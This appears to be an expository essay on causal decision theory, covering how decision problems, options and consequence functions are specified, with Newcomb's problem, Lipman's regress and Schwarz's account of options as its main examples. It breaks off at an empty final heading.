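# Specifying the decision problem and the consequence function in causal decision theory

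## What does causal decision theory take as given?

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's options by the results they would bring about, weighting each possible result by how likely the agent thinks it is. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which one option is a sign of a good result but doesn't cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed a first version in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon followed with their own versions. The main rival is evidential decision theory, which ranks an option by how good the news would be that the agent had taken it.

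To get advice from a decision theory, we have to supply its central formula with several inputs. Some are facts about the agent's mind, namely what she believes and what she wants. The others are which choice she is making, what her options are, and what would happen if she took each one. These are easier to overlook because textbook examples usually specify them in the first few lines.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

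A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how much the agent wants something. Ranking the things she wants doesn't determine their utilities, because a ranking carries no information about the distances between them. The standard solution is to use her preferences over lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work as well, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up the scale.

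An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities have to be able to vary with the option. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what sort of variation should count.

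### Savage's model and Jeffrey's

The usual way to set out a choice comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagines a man who finds five good eggs broken into a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, lying beside it.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
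| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The rows are the options, which Savage calls acts. The columns are states: ways the world might be that the choice does not affect. The cells hold outcomes (his word is "consequences"), and an outcome can be anything that might happen to the person and that he could care about. Savage then makes a neat formal move. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are, for his purposes, one act, so he defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. Write f(s) for the outcome of act f in state s, P for the agent's credences and u for her utilities. The expected utility of an act is

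U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

The consequence function is the rule that fills in the cells by assigning an outcome (or the chances of various outcomes) to each option in each state. In Savage's model, it is already built into the acts. Savage considered the worry that a person may not know what his acts would lead to. For instance, the cook might be unsure whether one rotten egg ruins a six-egg omelette. Savage's answer is to split the states into four, one for each combination of a good or rotten sixth egg and a yes or no answer to that question. This works, and Savage thought it worked in full generality, but someone still has to specify the outcome in every cell of the larger table.

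Causal decision theory also takes the choice of states and outcomes as given. Savage held that people can only reason about "small worlds", simplified situations that leave out most of what is uncertain. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them and left the choice to judgement and experience. Outcomes must also be described in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who enjoys lemonade only in hot weather. For that person, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse to have a stable utility, so the description has to include the weather.

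Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does away with the three-way division between acts, states and consequences. Everything in it is a proposition, including the agent's own acts, and an agent chooses by making a proposition true. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines the desirability of an act A as E(u | A), the utility the agent expects conditional on A's being true. This is more economical than Savage's scheme, and the agent no longer has to rank functions that nobody could perform. But acts have no special standing in the formalism. An agent can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one, and both propositions appear in her ranking although she can bring about neither. Something other than the ranking therefore has to determine which propositions are her options. According to the encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey differs from Savage in leaving the distinctions between acts, states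 and consequences to the application of the theory.

Causal decision theorists have borrowed from both Savage and Jeffrey. In *Decision Problems*, for example, Joyce (1999) keeps Savage's separation of acts, states and outcomes but treats all three as propositions, as Jeffrey does.

### The two formulas

Lewis opened his 1981 paper *Causal decision theory* by granting that Jeffrey's theory is simple, elegant and powerful, and that it gets by without mentioning causes. The evidential formula, in Jeffrey's style, is

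V(A) = Σ P(S | A) V(AS), summed over the states S.

Here AS is the proposition that the agent takes A and S is true, V measures how much she values a proposition's being true, and P(S | A) is her credence in S conditional on A, which is P(AS) divided by P(A). Lewis's causal formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) V(AK), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present options. In a simple case it is a list with an entry for every option: if she did this, that would follow; if she did the other thing, something else would. As Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains, Lewis let the entries give chances where no single outcome is determined, so that a hypothesis about a coin toss can include a half chance of heads. (Theorists disagree about what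 makes such a hypothesis true.)

An evidential theorist can also use dependency hypotheses as her states, and her formula then becomes Σ P(K | A) V(AK). It differs from Lewis's only in weighting each hypothesis by P(K | A) instead of P(K). If taking an option would give the agent no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, the two weights are equal and so are the verdicts. In Newcomb's problem, both the weights and the verdicts differ.

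### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest contribution to Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. The agent knows all this, and the being has already made its prediction.

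| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose for simplicity that utility goes up in step with dollars. There are two dependency hypotheses, one for each column, and p is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Then the causal values are:

- One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

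Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability p the agent assigns to the box being full.

For the evidential values, suppose that the being is right 99% of the time, whichever option the agent takes:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing now has a much higher evidential value than two-boxing, and it keeps the higher value as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

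Nozick uses another case to argue that the causal calculation should prevail. A man knows that one of two men, S or T, is his father. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career to one in baseball. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because that would be evidence that he does not carry the gene. The choice can change the son's estimate of who his father is without changing who his father is. Nozick did not treat this as a proof, because whatever makes this case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the problem impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended some form of cheating.

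### What the calculation assumed

The arithmetic above is trivial. Nearly all of the work was in setting up the problem, and small changes to that set-up produce different advice from the same formula.

Causal decision theory takes the agent's options as given. The calculation compared two because the problem statement allows only two. One of Gardner's readers proposed a third, taking only the box with the $1,000. Another suggested finding a bystander, before choosing, who would pay $10,000 for whatever the chosen boxes turned out to contain. If that sale were available, an agent with a credence p below 0.9% that the opaque box is full should prefer it to keeping both boxes, since 1,000,000p + 1,000 would be less than 10,000. This added option would change what she should do, even though her beliefs and desires stayed the same.

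The moment of choice matters even more. The agent in the calculation chooses after the being has made its prediction. Several readers wrote that their answer would depend on whether the prediction came before or after they had started thinking about the problem, and they had a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can think it rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. At the earlier time the contents of the box do depend on what the agent does. If the being reads her disposition with 99% accuracy, and she later acts on it, then $990,000 and $11,000 are the causal values of the two dispositions she might cultivate. So the causal formula favours one-boxing or two-boxing according to when the decision takes place. (A further dispute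 is whether the thing she decides is an act at all, or instead a policy or the output of an algorithm.)

The states also have to be chosen. "Full" and "empty" seem the natural columns, but "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" also cover every possibility. Under those headings, taking one box yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither row is better in every column. If the agent treats these columns as her K's and gives "right" a credence of 0.99, Lewis's formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, which are the evidential numbers. Lewis rules this out by admitting only dependency hypotheses as K's, and whether the prediction is right depends partly on the agent's own choice. Other causal theorists, including Howard Sobel and James Joyce, have written formulas that give the same answer however one divides up the states.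 Under the "right" and "wrong" headings, these formulas recover the $1,000 gap only by using the probability that the prediction would be right if the agent took a given option. Someone must therefore still supply the causal information, through the choice of probabilities instead of the choice of columns.

That information is the claim that what is in the box does not depend on what the agent does now. In *Prisoners Dilemma*, Lewis makes this a numbered clause in the statement of the problem, just as he does the offer of the thousand. A table cannot show this independence. The table for the student's exam, with "pass" and "fail" as the columns, has the same pattern as the Newcomb table, with one row better in both columns. But the row-by-row argument is a mistake in the exam case, because studying affects whether she passes.

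The person telling the story of Newcomb's problem usually just stipulates that the opaque box's contents don't depend causally on the agent's choice. An agent who values money linearly must be more than 99.9% confident of this for causal decision theory to favor taking both boxes. Suppose she has some credence c in a third dependency hypothesis, on which the contents somehow do follow her choice, so that taking one box would get her $1,000,000 and taking both would get her $1,000. (Some of Nozick's correspondents were willing to consider backward causation.) Taking both is better by $1,000 if either ordinary hypothesis holds and worse by $999,000 if the third does. Its expected advantage in dollars is therefore 1,000 − 1,000,000c, which is negative when c is above 0.001.

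Jeffrey came to suspect that some versions of the problem stipulate too much. Suppose the agent is told that the prediction was correct for 99% of people who took one box and 99% of those who took both, and also that 99% of people chose as predicted, both among those whose box was full and among those whose box was empty. If she adopts all these figures as her conditional credences, her credence that she will take one box must be exactly one half before she begins to deliberate. In an ordinary decision, that credence can change as she deliberates. Jeffrey's objection does not affect the calculation above, which used only the being's accuracy given each choice, but it shows that a description can settle more about a decision than its author intended.

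### Two supplied inputs

A supplied input is something a theory needs to produce a verdict but does not itself determine. The assumptions above fall under two such inputs. The first is the identity of the decision, meaning who is choosing, when, and among which options. The second is the consequence function, which comes with the division into states and the claim about what depends on what.

Credences and utilities also come from outside the formula. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as recommending an act based on what an agent values and how she sees the world. But credences and utilities are the agent's attitudes, so it is no problem if they differ from person to person. Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same information might well have different credences, and the formula applies equally well to both. The two supplied inputs instead determine which options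 the agent's attitudes are used to compare and what she would get if she took one.

The consequence function can be folded into the credences only to a degree. An agent who is unsure what her options would lead to can spread her credence over several dependency hypotheses, as in the case of Savage's cook. But each dependency hypothesis is already a complete account of what would follow from every option, so each is itself a candidate consequence function. Her credences measure how strongly she believes each candidate, but they don't determine what would make one true, or why "the opaque box is full" belongs in the set when "the prediction is right" does not.

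## Is a decision theory incomplete if it does not supply these inputs?

Causal decision theory does not specify the options or what depends on them, so someone else must supply both. Whether this makes the theory incomplete depends on what a complete decision theory must do, and people have applied three quite different standards.

A theory is *complete for specified problems* if it gives a verdict on every problem whose options, states, outcomes, credences and utilities are already specified. Lewis's formula comes close. If the list of options is finite and the sums are well defined, it assigns every option a number and recommends the option with the highest. But an infinite list may have no best option, as when someone will receive any sum of money they name. Logicians similarly call a proof system complete if it can derive everything that follows from any set of premises.

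A theory is *complete as guidance* if an agent can use it to get from an unstructured problem to a choice. Suppose a woman's elderly father has had a fall. Before she can draw up a decision table and apply Lewis's formula, she has to work out whether the question is where he lives or who looks after him, whether the decision is hers or his, and how far ahead to look.

A theory is *complete as a procedure* if it takes a description of a world, and of an agent somewhere in it, and returns the best action available to that agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set this standard for the theory of artificial agents in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They accept that no computer could run such a procedure, but they want one because they think people who can't formally state what it means to find the best decision are probably not ready to build systems that approximate it. Completeness in this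 sense is different from giving guidance. The woman with the injured father could not use a procedure that needs a full description of the world, and good advice for her need not be a formal procedure.

These standards of completeness have little to do with whether a decision theory is correct. The rule "take whichever option comes first on the list" is complete for specified problems, but it is a bad way to choose.

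### The case for a division of labour

On what might be called the division-of-labour view, a decision theory should aim to be complete only for problems that have already been specified. Logic does not supply an argument's premises or determine whether they are true, and nobody considers this a defect. Similarly, whether a vaccine has severe side effects in one patient in 100,000 is a question for medicine. A decision theory that answered it would have to include a good deal of epidemiology, and one that answered every such question would have to include all of science. The theory applies to patients, juries and central banks alike because it has no subject matter of its own.

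In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) takes his task to be to prescribe what an agent should do given her own understanding of the problem, not to tell her what the problem really is. He treats the principle of maximising expected utility as a conditional claim. If an agent can set out her choice as a table and reach probability and utility judgements about everything in it, she should pick the option with the highest expected utility. If she can't, the theory is "not false, but inapplicable".

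One of his examples is a choice between walking to an appointment, which means arriving a little late, and taking a bus, which will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. He gives the bus a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic, and gives walking −1 either way. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus has an expected utility of −0.5 and is the better choice. The bus is better whenever the probability of heavy traffic is below two thirds.

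Now suppose that the agent has forgotten about a possible strike. There is a one in five chance that no bus will come, which would have a utility of −5, and the traffic figures hold otherwise. The bus is now worth 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.4, so she should walk. The formula worked equally well both times, but the first table omitted the strike. A defender of the division of labour would attribute the error to her beliefs about the buses rather than to her decision theory.

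Bradley thinks some tables are better than others, because a good framing has to balance the quality of the decisions it leads to against the effort of reaching them. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should include the chance of rain and leave out the chance of a dust storm on Mars. She should also leave out anything she cannot judge, however relevant it may be. These standards are sensible, but applying them is somewhat circular. Bradley counts a feature as more relevant the more the options' expected values would change with its probability or utility. To measure the strike's relevance this way, an agent would already need a table that includes the strike. In practice she relies on a rough sense of what matters, which she gets from experience and not from the theory.

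How much of this work the agent has to do also depends on the theory. Bradley wants theories to be "representation tolerant", meaning that they should apply to whatever description of her problem the agent finds useful. He finds Savage's theory intolerant, and gives the example of health insurance. The natural table has "good health" and "poor health" as its columns and amounts of income in its cells. Savage's theory requires that an outcome be equally desirable in every state, but money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. It also requires that the states not depend on the act, but people with insurance may take less care of themselves. To fix the first problem, the agent has to describe her outcomes in much more detail, including the support she can expect from friends and charities. To fix the second, she has to replace the columns with combinations of the genetic, environmental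 and other factors that link buying insurance to her health.

Lewis's formula removes the first of these burdens because it assigns a value to each combination of an option and a dependency hypothesis, so the value of money can vary with health. It keeps the second, since the columns must still be hypotheses about how her health depends on buying insurance. Which inputs a theory needs therefore depends partly on how the theory is designed, which the comparison with logic tends to obscure.

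### What goes into structuring a decision

Condorcet, in a text he wrote to prepare for the French constitution of 1793, divided decision-making into three phases. People first discuss the principles and the various aspects of an issue, then clarify the question until opinions combine into a few general ones, and only then choose among these. Modern decision theory is mostly about the last phase. The work that comes before the table belongs to the earlier phases and has at least ten parts. For the woman with the injured father, these would be roughly as follows.

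| Part of the work | What she has to settle |
|---|---|
| Scope | Is the question only where he lives, or also whether she gives up her job? |
| Subdivision | Is this one decision, or one about housing now and another about care later? |
| Agency | Does she decide, does he, or does the whole family? |
| Timing | Must they choose before he leaves hospital, or can they try something for a month? |
| Options | Which arrangements exist, and could she devise a new one? |
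| Control | Can she count on herself to visit every day, or should she treat that as uncertain? |
| Framing | Does she describe a move as losing his home or as gaining company? |
| Horizon | Which effects count, on whom, and over how many years? |
| Criteria | How should she weigh his safety against his independence? |
| Restructuring | What would lead her to reopen any of this? |

("Framing" here means only choosing a description, whereas Bradley uses the word for setting up the whole problem.) The answers to several of these questions together determine which decision she is making. What she can control affects what counts as an option and what counts as a state. Daily visits are part of an option if she can rely on herself to make them. Otherwise they are part of the state, like the weather and the traffic.

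The same questions come up in public policy, where the answers are often contentious. A government can ask how to dispose safely of existing radioactive waste, or it can ask more broadly how the country should produce its energy and whether to do so in a way that creates more waste. Opponents of nuclear power tend to prefer the broader question and supporters the narrower one, because the narrower question takes the existing power stations for granted. No formula could show that either side is mistaken. This supports the division-of-labour view, since it is hard to see why a theory of rational choice should settle the scope of energy policy. But it also means that structuring a decision involves value judgements, well before anyone assigns utilities.

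Sometimes, however, a decision theory does bear on whether a table is acceptable. Suppose a road-building project will lead to two expected deaths among its workers, and opponents want to stop it for that reason. The company replies that the money would then go to other road projects, where the same number of workers would suffer three expected deaths. Stopping the project prevents two expected deaths if the horizon includes only this project, but results in one more expected death overall if it includes the others. If the people deciding care about deaths on any road project, causal decision theory implies that the table with the narrower horizon is wrong, though it can't supply the figure of three. The theory evaluates each option by what would follow from it, and the three expected deaths elsewhere would follow from stopping the project.

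### Models of agents and procedures for building them

The division of labour requires someone else to specify the decision problem. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that in the main uses of decision theory, nobody has done this in advance. He allows that an abstract study of decision problems can perhaps ignore the question of what an agent's options are. But philosophers and social scientists also use decision theory as a model of how belief, desire and action fit together. The model may be descriptive of how people choose, prescriptive of how they ought to choose, or constitutive, meaning that it implicitly defines what it is to be an agent with certain beliefs and desires. Schwarz argues that the theorist cannot assume on any of these readings that the options are simply part of a well-defined problem.

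His point is easiest to see with prediction. Even a full account of someone's credences and utilities does not determine what she will do until one adds what she could have done. The constitutive use may raise the greatest difficulty for the division of labour. Suppose a man walks past an ice cream stall on a hot day. If he had money with him, this is some evidence that he cared more about the money than the ice cream. If he had left his wallet at home, it is evidence of very little. Anyone who wants to read beliefs and desires off behaviour therefore needs the options first, and can't wait for the man to supply them, because his own view of his options is among the things to be worked out. Schwarz notes that the problem arises in Savage's framework too, where the question becomes which functions from states to outcomes should count as options. (His own answer introduces a special class of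 propositions to serve as options.)

A defender of the division of labour can reply that this shows that we need a theory of options, not that causal decision theory must include one. A psychologist who predicts choices also needs a theory of perception, and nobody faults Lewis for not providing one. The reply has some force, but anyone who makes it accepts that causal decision theory alone is not yet a model of an agent.

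Soares and Fallenstein start with the most obvious way to find the best decision, which is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and choose the action with the highest. They then ask what the available actions are, and what it means to say that something would happen if the agent took one of them. Both questions become pressing when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, since it will in fact take only one action. They set the first question aside to focus on the second, so even they work with a supplied list of actions.

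Their first complaint about causal decision theory is that it is "underspecified". The version they mean represents the world as a causal graph, with the agent's action as a single node. To evaluate an action, one cuts the node's links to its own causes, sets it to the action in question and traces the effects. The procedure is precise if one has the graph. But an accurate description of a machine contains transistors, not a node labelled "action", and it isn't obvious how to get from that description to the graph.

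They also think that causal decision theory gives bad advice in some problems, such as a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, but that is a separate objection. A philosopher who accepts the theory's verdict on the prisoner's dilemma still has to say where the graph comes from, and can reject the verdict while agreeing that the theory gives a definite answer in that case. Evidential decision theory is underspecified too, because it also requires a set of possible actions and a way of expressing the proposition that the agent takes each one.

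### Which parts make a theory distinct?

One way to find out what a theory can leave to others is to take it apart and see which pieces distinguish it from its rivals. Let M be the background model. It contains whatever the theorist assumes at the outset, including the causal structure of the case, the agent's credences and the acts open to her. Let Π be the set of available plans. A plan may be a single act, or a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A one-off choice then has the following form:

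choose the plan π in Π for which score(prospect(π, M)) is highest.

A prospect is what the agent faces if she adopts a plan, usually a probability for each possible outcome. The formula consists of the set of plans, a supposition rule that turns each plan into a prospect, and a rule that turns each prospect into a number. The supposition rule determines what changes and what stays fixed when one supposes that the agent adopts a plan.

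In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential theorists agree about almost all of this. They consider the same two plans, and both score a prospect by averaging utilities. They differ over the prospects, because the evidential theorist lets the chance that the opaque box is full vary with the plan, while the causal theorist uses the same chance for both. So causal decision theory has to contain a supposition rule, since nothing else distinguishes it from evidential decision theory, its main rival.

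A theory can also be distinctive in how it scores prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility ranks lotteries without explaining how an act gives rise to one. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory ranks them differently. Consider a choice between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, for someone whose utility is proportional to dollars. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 40. Buchak's theory lets the agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring it. The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she should take the $40. Either a causal or an evidential theorist could adopt this rule, since their dispute over Newcomb's problem isn't about how to score prospects.

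The set of plans is different again. Theories do disagree about what sort of thing belongs in it, and some proposals evaluate whole policies from a standpoint before the agent has observed anything. But no theory is defined by a particular list. To be a distinct theory, causal decision theory has to fix the kind of thing that agents choose, and it can leave the members of the list to be filled in case by case. (A theory that covers a series of choices needs more, including a rule for how an earlier plan bears on a later choice and a rule for learning from what happens in between.)

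On this analysis, the consequence function comes partly from the supposition rule and partly from M. Causal decision theory must itself contain the instruction to hold fixed whatever does not depend causally on the agent's choice. M can supply the information that the contents of the box are among those things, just as medicine can supply information about a vaccine's side effects.

The comparison with logic works well for M but badly for the supposition rule, which is more like a rule of inference than a premise. If two causal theorists agree on every physical fact about a case but disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent acts differently, they have different theories with the same name, rather than one theory with different inputs. The charge of underspecification is therefore strongest when it concerns what "depends causally" means, and weaker when it concerns who supplies the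 facts.

### Deciding how to decide

Choosing how to set up a problem is itself a decision, which people make with better and worse results. An agent could try to apply causal decision theory to it by choosing the set-up with the highest expected utility. But to calculate that, she would need another table, with possible set-ups as its rows, and she would have to choose that table too.

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a closely related regress about methods of deliberation. Suppose a person is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Her options include the different amounts she could save. She could also deliberate first, in any of several ways, so a fuller description of her problem would include those methods of deliberation as options. She could also deliberate about which method to use, and a still fuller description would include ways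 of doing that. Each addition has the same justification as the one before.

Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, raised the prior question of whether there is a regress problem here at all. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational for people to stop after a few steps, as they do in daily life. A natural answer is that after a step or two, the likely gain from another round of analysis is smaller than the effort, so an agent does better to follow her intuition. This seems right, but it explains only why she may stop, not which options and outcomes she should have in view when she does.

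The economist Barton Lipman treated the regress mathematically in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), which begins with a remark that Savage made in 1967. Expected utility theory implies that a person betting on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

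In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or an option that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Whether the number is prime is a matter of logic, but she doesn't know the answer, so Lipman lets her treat both answers as possible. If she gives each a credence of one half, both options have an expected value of $100. If she could find out before choosing, she would expect to get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, or $150 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to $50 for the computation. But she may not know what it will cost, or whether her calculator can handle it. She could buy a book of algorithms to help her choose a method, but she may be unsure about the book as well.

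Lipman asks whether this expansion ever stops. He starts with a set of actions and adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce her uncertainty about them. He then adds her uncertainty about those procedures, the procedures for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. The process would stop at a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on without end does not generally reach one. A procedure that runs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on upwards belongs to no finite level, but becomes possible once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman therefore continues past them, using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond an infinite sequence. He proves that a fixed point always exists if there is a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty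 a single computation can address.

The regress therefore does not make the idea of a fully described problem incoherent. At the fixed point there is no further procedure to consider, and Lipman argues that the agent can only choose what seems best to her. The modeller, not the agent, goes through the infinite sequence.

But the result does little to make a theory complete as guidance. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists, but not how to construct it. It also takes the agent's initial perception of her situation as given, and Lipman says he has no account of how the objective facts lead to that perception. He expects it to matter how the problem is presented to her. If 45,000 strategies are listed in rows, for example, she is likely to notice that the second is better than the first in every case, but much less likely to notice if the better one is in row 20,000. The construction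 also starts from a set of feasible actions and adds every way of thinking about them, without explaining where the actions came from.

Thorstad doubts that such limits have much to do with the problems that people with finite minds face. He would assess each level separately. Someone booking a hotel might take the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She may end up with a barely adequate room after rejecting an excellent one for $100 that was six miles away. Thorstad judges her method rational, because comparing every room would have taken too much effort, but not her booking. On this view, parts of the hierarchy can make sense before anyone has solved all of it, and most people face only the first few levels. This removes the regress, but it assumes that the problem at each level is already well posed, with its own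 options and expected utilities.

The regress argument gives the division-of-labour view some support. An agent can't obtain all of her set-ups by maximising expected utility, because each calculation needs a set-up that she already has. But the argument still allows a decision theory to constrain set-ups. Lewis's requirement that the columns of the table be dependency hypotheses rules out "the prediction is right" as a column in Newcomb's problem, without anyone weighing the benefits of one set of columns against another. A theory could restrict the list of options in the same way, by a rule that the agent's situation either satisfies or doesn't. This would not start a regress, because applying the rule would not be another choice for the theory to evaluate.

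## What counts as one of the agent's options?

In his 1981 paper, Lewis proposed a rule for listing an agent's options. Her options are the most specific propositions about how she acts that she can make true at will. They must form a partition, meaning that in each possible world exactly one of them is true. For a hiker at a fork in the path, "I keep walking" is not an option, because she can make the more specific proposition "I go left" true.

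In *What are our options?*, Schwarz objects that in some cases nothing satisfies the definition. Suppose someone can raise her hand at will. Julius Caesar did cross the Rubicon, so by raising her hand she makes it true that she raises her hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This longer proposition is more specific, so it is a better candidate for her option under Lewis's rule. The same goes for keeping her hand down. All her options would then imply that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so they would leave out the possible worlds where he didn't and would not form the partition that the definition requires.

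This would be harmless if she were certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. But suppose she is unsure, and is on a quiz show where raising her hand is a bet that he did. If her option includes the fact that he crossed, she can't lose the bet.

The agent has no influence over Caesar, but that doesn't show that she fails to make the longer proposition true. She has no influence over whether she has a hand either, and "I raise my hand" is logically equivalent to "I have a hand, and either I don't have one or I raise it". If lack of influence over one part ruled out the longer proposition, it would also rule out raising her hand.

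Schwarz first tried to repair the definition by adding that no option may imply a fact that is outside the agent's control and that she is uncertain about. He later gave up this repair in *What are our options? (again)* because of a counterexample. Bob believes correctly, but without being sure, that the button in front of him is a light switch. His options should be pressing it and not pressing it, but the repaired definition also allows "I press it if and only if it is a light switch", which he can make true or false. Suppose he will win a prize worth 100 by pressing a light switch or by leaving any other button alone, and his credence that this button is a light switch is 0.8. Pressing has an expected utility of 80. The "if and only if" option has an expected utility of 100, but Bob doesn't know whether carrying it out would mean pressing the button.

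### Descriptions that say too much or too little

The trouble in both cases is that one act has many descriptions, and its expected utility depends on which of them we use. Schwarz's main example is a walker who finds a shrub whose berries are either blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, but suppose the walker's credence in tutsan is 0.8. Let eating a blueberry have a utility of 1, eating a tutsan berry −10, and eating nothing 0. Then:

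- "I eat a berry from this shrub": 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7.8
- "I eat a blueberry from this shrub": 1

These are two descriptions of the same act. The second makes eating look better than walking on, because supposing that the walker eats a blueberry rules out poisoning. Evidential and causal theorists both get this result, so both need to exclude the second description from the agent's options.

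An option can also be described too vaguely. Suppose someone will be rewarded for closing her eyes by accident and punished for closing them on purpose. She can't bring about an accident, so she sensibly keeps them open. Since she is unlikely to close them on purpose, she thinks that if they do close, it will probably be by accident. "I close my eyes" therefore has a high expected utility, but it would be bad advice, because she could follow it only by closing them on purpose. This argument assumes that she can have credences about her own choice while she deliberates, which some theorists deny.

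To say what a good description must be like, we first need a suitable sense of "can". A hiker at a junction can go left because the way she goes depends on what she believes and wants, whereas someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants. In Schwarz's definition, an agent can do something if a decision available to her would bring it about, and a decision is available if she would make it given some other possible beliefs and desires. An agent can have options in this sense even if her choice is fully determined. Schwarz then considers five conditions on a good description.

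| Condition | What it requires | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can make the option true. | The theory tells a hiker to fly. |
| Cover | For anything she can make true, choosing some option would make it true. | The table for a fork in the path lists only the left turn. |
| Maximality | No option implies another. | "Raise a hand" appears alongside "raise my left hand". |
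| Modal Certainty | She is certain that she can make the option true. | "Eat a blueberry" is an option for the walker. |
| Deliberational Certainty | She could rationally become certain that it is true just by deciding. | Someone with one safe and one poisonous berry, who can't tell them apart, has the option "eat the safe one". |

The person with two berries satisfies Modal Certainty because she knows that one of her available decisions would lead to her eating the safe berry, even though she doesn't know which decision.

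Schwarz doesn't claim to prove the first three conditions. The last two are meant to capture the idea that decision theory should advise an agent from her own point of view. He thinks Deliberational Certainty has better support, because in standard models of deliberation an agent becomes certain of an option when she chooses it. Modal Certainty is harder to motivate. A rational agent can be unsure of her own beliefs and desires, which also go into the formula, so it isn't clear why she must be sure of her options.

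### The marksman

Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture and the direction of his rifle to the wind, the distance and the quality of the gun. He in effect chooses among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each combination. The certainty conditions then require thousands of propositions that he is certain he can make true, or that he could become certain of by deciding. But he has no idea what forces his joints exert. Suppose someone offers him a prize for exerting one exact combination. If exerting that combination, so described, were one of his options, he would be irrational not to win the prize.

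Schwarz is unconvinced by the reply that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target and his body does the rest, because the marksman can voluntarily point the rifle one way or another, and his goals and information explain which way he points it. No description of his options is both loose enough for him to be certain of them and precise enough to cover what he can do.

An agent with only two options has a milder version of the problem. A hiker may be very confident that she can turn left, but it would be odd for her to bet her life on it. Whether she can turn left also depends on her legs and the ground, so even Ability makes her options depend on facts that she may not know.

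### Acts that may fail

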